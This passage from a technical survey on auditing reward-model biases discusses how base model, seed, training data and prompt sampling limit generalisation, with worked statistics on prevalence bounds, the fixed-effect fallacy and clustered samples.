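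Christian and colleagues describe the inherited difference as surprisingly durable. This fits the Qwen and GRM results, but in their main experiment, an amount of preference data that many developers can obtain removed most of the difference. They also cite a 2026 study by Murthy and colleagues, which followed value trade-offs in language models through RLHF and likewise found that gaps between base models narrowed but did not close.

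### Forty base models and accuracy

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, ran a larger controlled comparison, though they measured accuracy on RewardBench instead of values. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, all on the same small public dataset, HelpSteer2. They tuned the learning rate separately for each base model, which avoids favouring the models that a shared rate would suit best.

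At the end of 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. Ahrabian and colleagues found that replacing Llama with the best base model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14% of the Llama score. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families outperformed Llama most consistently.

The name of a model family does not fully specify the base model, however. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained reward models on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had the same pretraining but different later training. The three Tulu 3 versions come from successive stages of one openly published training process. The table gives percentage accuracy:

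| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Chat, hard pairs | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Tulu 3, fine-tuned on example answers | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3, then trained with DPO | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on checkable tasks | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

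Fine-tuning on example answers raised overall accuracy by 11.3 points, and the two later stages lowered it by 4.0 points. Two reward models whose developers both report using "Llama 3.1 8B" may therefore have been trained from quite different versions of the model. An auditor who groups reward models by base model should record the exact version.

Ahrabian and colleagues also tried to find out what made some base models better. They estimated how familiar each model was with different types of text, such as code, books and scientific papers, from the probabilities it gave to sample documents. Adding these estimates to five other features reduced the average error in predicting a reward model's accuracy from 3.2% to 1.7%. This is only an association, because the 40 models differ in many other ways. Extra features can also improve the fit to 40 data points by chance.

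The study doesn't show how these reward models' preferences differ. Two models can both score 83% while making different mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models that differed only in their seeds. The gains of up to 14% suggest that the base model matters, but a bias found in a Llama-based model could be stronger, weaker or absent in a more accurate model built on Qwen.

### The random seed

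A difference between two reward models is evidence of an effect of the base model only if it is larger than the difference between two training runs on the same base model. Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds in each of their controlled comparisons, so an audit needs other evidence about how much the seed matters.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, studied ten reward models with the same data and settings. For each preferred response in RewardBench, they calculated the variance of the ten scores. The variances ranged from 3 to 14.

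These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each model's scores. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points. That would be modest for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose scores for different tokens have a standard deviation of 3.46, but very large for ArmoRM, whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a point. Part of the variance may also come from the free constant.

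*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) appears to describe the same ensemble and gives more useful figures. The models score responses on a scale from 1 to 20. Taking the gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses cancels any constant added to both. The variance of this gap across models averaged 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning, so the models agreed much more closely about reasoning.

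Suppose the models' gaps for a pair follow a bell curve with an average of 1 point. With a variance of 2.37, about a quarter of models would score the wrong response higher, compared with almost none at a variance of 0.09. But gaps can also vary among models that prefer the same response, as when one model gives a gap of 1 and another a gap of 3. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the variance reflects real differences in learned preferences. Counting the pairs on which the ten models choose different responses would test this more directly.

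The ten models were also less separate than the description suggests. Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model built on Gemma 2B, attached nine more scoring layers to it, then trained all ten scoring layers with the rest of the model frozen. All ten models therefore use the same hidden states and differ only in the 2,048 weights that turn those states into a score. Scores from ten models trained fully separately could differ more, because each model could also learn different hidden states.

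Longer training should reduce the disagreement between the ten layers because, with the rest of the network frozen, they all have the same best solution. At the learning rate used, about 2,000 steps could move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most, which is about as large as the random starting weights in such a layer typically are. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left over from those starting weights.

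*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which response pairs to label, reports RewardBench 2 scores for reward models produced by running the whole procedure with five seeds. The standard deviation of the score was 1.1 percentage points for methods that choose pairs by a fixed rule and 2.5 for methods that choose them partly at random. In a separate check of reward model training, one measure varied by 0.072 across seeds. If other reward models vary this much, the smallest gains that Ahrabian and colleagues found, of about 3%, could be due to the seed, but a gain of 14% is much too large for that.

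The best evidence about preferences comes from the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for each task and model size. Some shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for preference training, while others started from separate pretraining runs. On responses unlike the training data, models from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than models that shared one. A policy also became tuned to the particular reward model used to train it, so the reward models disagreed more about its answers as training continued.

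This result complicates the explanation for the gap between Llama and Gemma, because chance in pretraining can change the preferences a base model passes on, even when its developers change neither its design nor its data. Christian and colleagues argue that the differences they found are more systematic, since they appear across several sizes and versions of each family. To measure how much of the gap is due to chance, researchers would have to pretrain several copies of one base model from different seeds, build a reward model on each, and compare the spread in their rankings of agency and communion words with the gap between Llama and Gemma.

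## What a handful of audited models can support

Reward models with different base models, data or seeds can have different preferences, so a bias in five audited models may be absent from a sixth. After testing a few models, an auditor might want to claim any of the following:

- Existence: at least one reward model has the bias.
- Prevalence: most reward models have it.
- Prediction: a particular reward model that nobody has tested has it.

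An existence claim needs only one model and a sound test. Wang and colleagues tested a single Skywork model to show that a reward model can favour triple spaces. The result matters to anyone who trains a policy with that model, and it gives other auditors a hypothesis to test. But auditors who try many models have to report all of them. With 26 unbiased models tested independently at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74%, so the usual corrections for multiple tests apply.

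### From "some" to "most"

A prevalence claim concerns a population, such as all the reward models that developers released with open weights in a given year. Suppose a share p of the population has the bias and the auditor picks n models at random. The chance that all n have the bias is pⁿ. If they all do, the auditor can rule out every p for which this chance is below 0.05. The smallest value left is the 95% lower bound:

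p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all with the bias | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five models is the smallest sample that can show, with 95% confidence, that most models have a bias, and all five must have it. If only four do, the lower bound on the share of models with the bias drops to 34%. In a sample of ten, at least nine must have it.

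*Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* recommends a similar approach for studies of people, in which researchers test each participant separately and then estimate how common the effect is in the population. It notes that the method also works for neural networks. Errors in the individual tests affect the bound. If 5% of unbiased models test positive, the bound for five models falls from 55% to about 53%. If the tests miss some real biases, the true prevalence is higher than the estimate.

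*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* argues that prevalence often matches a researcher's hypothesis better than the population average does. For example, if half of all reward models strongly reward flattery and the other half penalise it just as strongly, the average effect is zero even though no model is neutral.

The probability that the next model has the bias is different from the lower bound, and calculating it requires a starting assumption about how common the bias is. If the auditor considered every prevalence from 0 to 100% equally likely before the audit, and all five audited models tested positive, the probability that a sixth model has the bias is 6/7, or 86%. This holds only if the sixth model is also picked at random from the same population. An auditor usually wants to know about a specific model, such as the one a company used to train its chatbot, and that model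 may differ from the sample in ways that affect the bias.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Audits often use thousands of prompts but only a few models, and the many prompts can make a claim about models look better supported than it is. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same mistake in language research and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley explain it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) with a thought experiment about nouns and verbs.

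Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. A researcher picks some of each at random, and the nouns happen to be easier. People will do better on these nouns, and testing more people will only shrink the p-value. A second researcher, with different words, could find equally strong evidence that verbs are easier. Each result holds for the words tested but not for nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, statistical tests that account for variation only among people or only among words can give false alarms at least ten times as often as intended.

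Ball and colleagues show that evaluations of language models have the same problem. They gave GPT-4 lists made up of two repeated words and asked how many times one of the words appeared. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers over 500 random lists.

| List length | Question first, "mango" and "peach" | Question first, "airedale" and "aspidistra" | List first, "mango" and "peach" |
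|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 21.0 |

For lists of 20 fruits with the question first, the margin of error from sampling 500 lists is about 4 percentage points. Putting the list first raised accuracy by 28 points, and replacing the fruits with a dog and a plant lowered it by almost 19. The margin of error therefore covers other lists of the same kind, but not lists of different words or prompts worded differently.

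*A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination* (Mitterer, 2022) makes a similar criticism of a study with more than 250,000 participants but only 10 names. Kumar and colleagues' prefix tests are even more exposed to this problem because they use one prefix per group.

Treating the audited models as fixed is a fallacy only if the researcher wants to generalise beyond them. *Analysis of variance* lists several competing definitions of fixed and random effects. Under one, an effect is fixed if it is interesting in itself and random if the researcher is interested in the population it came from. A developer who uses only one reward model can treat it as fixed, since the aim is to learn about that model alone. *What to do if N is two?* (2021) applies the distinction to neuroscience. Researchers who pool neurons from three animals can draw conclusions about those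 animals' neurons, but not about animals in general.

### Five models and 2,500 pairs

Suppose an auditor tests five reward models on 500 counterfactual pairs each and finds effect sizes of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 standard deviations, with a mean of 0.34.

If the auditor pools all 2,500 pairs, the standard error is 1/√2500 = 0.02. The 95% confidence interval is 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.02.

If the auditor treats the models as the sample, there are only five data points. Their standard deviation is 0.416, so the standard error of the average is 0.416/√5 = 0.186. With so few data points, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.776, the value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

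A prediction for a new model must also allow for how far that model may differ from the average. The prediction interval is 0.34 ± 2.776 × 0.416 × √(1 + 1/5).

| What the interval is for | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The average effect in these five models | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| The average effect in the population of models | −0.18 to 0.86 |
| The effect measured in one new model | −0.93 to 1.61 |

The pooled interval is evidence of the bias only in these five reward models. The other two intervals include zero, so the auditor doesn't know whether the average reward model has the bias, and can't predict even the direction of a new model's preference.

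The audit still shows that at least one model has the bias, because the effect of 0.9 in the first model is 20 standard errors above zero. It does not show that most models have the bias, because four significantly positive effects out of five put the lower bound on the share of models with the bias at only 34%.

*Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) explains that the pooled analysis is correct if every unit has the same true effect, but gives p-values that are too low if the effect varies across units. The paper notes that many statisticians recommend allowing for variation by default.

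Adding prompts would not solve the problem. If the five effects stayed the same, a million pairs per model would narrow the pooled interval to 0.339 to 0.341, but the intervals for the population average and for a new model would not change. With 20 models and the same average and spread, the interval for the population average would run from 0.15 to 0.53, which excludes zero. The interval for a new model would still run from −0.55 to 1.23, because the effect itself varies between models.

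Even these wide intervals assume that the effects in different models follow a bell curve, which five data points cannot confirm. The standard deviation is also uncertain. It is estimated at 0.416 but could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.20. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* warns that a prediction interval does not convey this uncertainty and recommends also reporting an interval for the standard deviation.

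The usual meta-analysis formula, given in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, is more conservative because it subtracts two from the number of studies instead of one. It gives a prediction interval for a new model from −1.10 to 1.78. A less cautious auditor might use 1.96 as the multiplier for the population average and get an interval from −0.02 to 0.70. *Random effects meta‐analysis* found in simulations that conventional intervals are consistently too short when the studies are few and differ widely, and that reasonable coverage requires at least ten studies.

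### Models with a common ancestor

The calculations so far assume that the models are independent, but many public reward models share a base model. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, 11 of the 26 models have names that identify them as eight-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3 or 3.1. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 appears to be a twelfth, although its name does not give its size.

Two similar models provide less information than two unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for seminar groups of students. If each group has m members, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, then

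design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

effective sample size = number of members in all groups / design effect

For ten reward models in two families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the ten models count as about 3.3 independent ones. The table shows how this effective sample size changes with the number of families.

| Families | Models per family | Total models | Effective sample size |
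|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 3.9 |

Adding 90 models from the same two families increases the effective sample size less than adding one from a new family. If the members of each family were identical, the effective sample size would equal the number of families. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for patients at the same clinic. The formula for effective sample size applies to averages, but it also gives a rough guide for prevalence claims. If all ten models in two families have a bias, using an effective sample size of 3.3 instead of 10 reduces the lower bound on prevalence from 74% to about 41%.

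In Zang and colleagues' translation results, 22 of 26 reward models had a significant drop in confidence. If the 26 were an independent random sample, the lower bound on prevalence would be 68%. But the 22 include all 12 of the small Llama-based models. Among the other 14, only 10 had a significant drop, and the bound falls to 46%. Without the Llama group, the audit no longer shows that most reward models lose confidence after translation.

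The 12 Llama-based models also have similar effect sizes. Their average effect for translation is 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.09, while the other 14 models average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.19. We can't tell how much of the similarity comes from the base model, because several of the 12 also share a developer, but the effective sample size depends only on how similar the models are, whatever the cause.

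The correlation depends on the attribute, so the effective sample size of a set of models varies with the hypothesis. When Zang and colleagues added a random web link, the effects in the same 12 models ranged from −0.165 to 0.530. For that perturbation, knowing that a model belongs to the Llama group would help much less in predicting its result.

### What has to be similar

An auditor who wants a representative sample has to decide which differences between models matter. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models have no clear principles for deciding this. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Researchers should use what they know about the influence of these three factors to determine which other models a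 finding applies to.

They also have to say what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Positional: they are in similar places in the network, such as the middle layers.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
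- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

To test the framework, Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token. The study used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size, all trained on the same data. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their position in the network was much less consistent. Claims about when these heads appear therefore generalise better across the Pythia models than claims about where they are.

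Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions. Trott also chose very simple heads and a narrow set of models, as a case where generalisation ought to work.

Auditors of reward models need to specify which part of a finding they expect to generalise. In *One Bias After Another*, making correct mathematics answers more verbose raised DeBERTa's accuracy but lowered that of the four newer models. The claim that reward models are sensitive to verbosity therefore holds for all five, but the claim that they favour it holds only for DeBERTa.

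Trott considers the objection that suitable models are too scarce, since most developers do not release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott agrees and adds that the existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because they reflect particular research and commercial interests. But a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate. Researchers can start with open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and not every study needs to examine all five kinds of correspondence. Trott expects that a full solution will require large-scale coordination between institutions.

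The objection is weaker for reward models than for base models. Training a reward model on top of an existing base model costs far less than pretraining, so auditors can train reward models with additional random seeds themselves, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. It is harder to increase the number of separately pretrained base models.

Another objection is that automated tools could examine each new model directly, which would make generalisation unnecessary. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of how the models resemble one another. But the objection is a good one for practical audits. Anyone who can download a reward model should test it instead of predicting its biases from other models, so prediction matters most for reward models that outsiders cannot run.

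### Open models, generative models and private models

Most published audits cover scalar reward models with open weights. Zang and colleagues audited 26 models, of which 21 are scalar, three are generative and two are DPO policies. Wang and colleagues tested only Skywork's V2 family and left generative reward models to future work.

Zang and colleagues' results allow one fairly close comparison between a scalar reward model and a generative one. They tested Qwen3-8B as a generative reward model, and they also tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which, judging by the names, is a scalar reward model built on Qwen3-8B. A positive effect size means that the perturbation lowered confidence.

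| Perturbation | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | −0.197 | 0.206 |
| Markdown structure | −0.107 | 0.166 |
| Synonyms | 0.347 | 0.109 |
| Translation | 0.435 | 0.141 |

Synonyms and translation lowered both models' confidence, but greater length and Markdown had opposite effects in the two models. The scalar model also had extra preference training, so the opposite effects may not come from the way each model gives its verdict. Still, an effect found by auditing a scalar model can be reversed in a generative judge with the same ancestor.

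Results from the audited models are hard to generalise to private reward models, mainly because the audited models are not a sample from that population. A company's reward model may be larger than the public ones and have a different base model, private preference data and its own instructions for raters. Testing more open-weight models improves the estimate for open-weight models, but no number of them provides a statistical bound for private ones.

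Any argument from public reward models to private ones has to rely on a shared cause. Suppose annotators for many independent datasets prefer confident answers, and reward models built on different base models all learn this preference from the data. A private reward model trained on similar judgements would then probably learn it too. The evidence would be weaker if the public models had all learned the preference from the same dataset.

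Even a good causal argument can be wrong about a private model, because the developer may have found and corrected the bias. The developer can settle the question by running the public tests on that model and publishing the results. OpenAI has published ARGO's rubrics for some of its reward models, but the rubrics differed between the two groups of raters. A result for one private reward model may therefore not apply even to another from the same company.

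### Prompts are also a sample

The same reasoning applies to prompts. Wang and colleagues measured how seven kinds of formatting affected the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of public datasets, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts that asked for guides to everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists.

The broad test could have missed the preference for lists because requests for guides were too rare. Suppose they make up 4% of the mixture, and a list adds 1 point to the score of a guide and nothing to other answers. The average effect is then 0.04 points. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error with 512 prompts is 0.11, so the auditor would almost certainly find nothing. The preference could also be reversed on other topics, making the effects cancel out, as happened with triple spaces.

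The narrow test has the opposite limitation. Language models wrote the 64 prompts from a one-sentence description of the topic, so the result supports a claim about similar requests for guides, but not about requests for advice, recipes or code. An auditor who wants to generalise to new topics has to treat each topic as one observation, so the 64 prompts together count as only one.

Without a reference judgement, the result also doesn't show a bias, since numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow.

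If the auditor wants to generalise to new models and new prompts at once, the analysis has to include both kinds of variation. Suppose every one of M models scores pairs for the same P prompts. The variance of the average effect is

σ_M²/M + σ_P²/P + σ_E²/(M × P)

Here σ_M² is the variance between models, and σ_P² is the variance between prompts that all the models share. The last term covers everything else, including cases where models react differently to the same prompt. With invented variances of 0.17, 0.2 and 0.8, the results are:

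| Models | Prompts | Pairs scored | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 125 | 2,500 | 0.102 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely changes the standard error here, but spreading the original 2,500 comparisons over 20 models nearly halves it. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the same approach for brain scans, where both the participants and the pictures they see are samples. According to the paper, running one analysis by participant and another by picture can still produce too many false positives.

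Splitting the variance in this way can also show whether a general claim makes sense. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in the accuracy of seven language models across benchmarks in more than 60 languages. On tests of understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46.3%, came from the interaction between model and benchmark, so a model's relative performance depended on the benchmark. If an audit found a similar interaction between reward models and topics, a statement such as "this model favours lists" would be misleading unless it named the topic.

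### A design that separates the causes

Public reward models usually differ in several ways at once, so researchers who want to know how far results generalise should train their own. They could train one for every combination of four base models, three preference datasets and three random seeds, for a total of 36. The datasets should be the same size, and the training settings should suit each base model equally well. All 36 models would then score the same counterfactual pairs on a wide range of topics, with human judgements of the same pairs for reference.

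The results would show which reward models an auditor can treat as similar. If models that differ only in their seeds disagree widely, an audit of one training run is weak evidence about the next. If the base model accounts for most of the variation, auditors should prioritise testing reward models built on different base models. If the dataset accounts for most of it, they should group reward models by training data. A strong interaction between base model and dataset would mean that some base models learn the bias only from certain data, so auditors would have to test the combinations separately.

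Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. Trott's case study combines four model sizes with nine seeds, but all the models have the same training data and none is a reward model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on more than one dataset, but with fixed seeds.

The full design would still include only four base models, however many seeds the researchers added. It would also leave out differences in training recipe unless they added recipe as a fourth factor, which would at least double the number of models.

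Such an experiment would also let the researchers test predictions directly. They could set aside all nine reward models built on one base model, predict their effects from the other 27, and compare the predictions with the measurements. Zang and colleagues' data already allow a rough version of this test. Predicting the effect of translation on the 12 small Llama-based models from the other 14 gives 0.25. The sign is correct, but the measured effects range from 0.44 to 0.74, so the prediction is too low for all 12.
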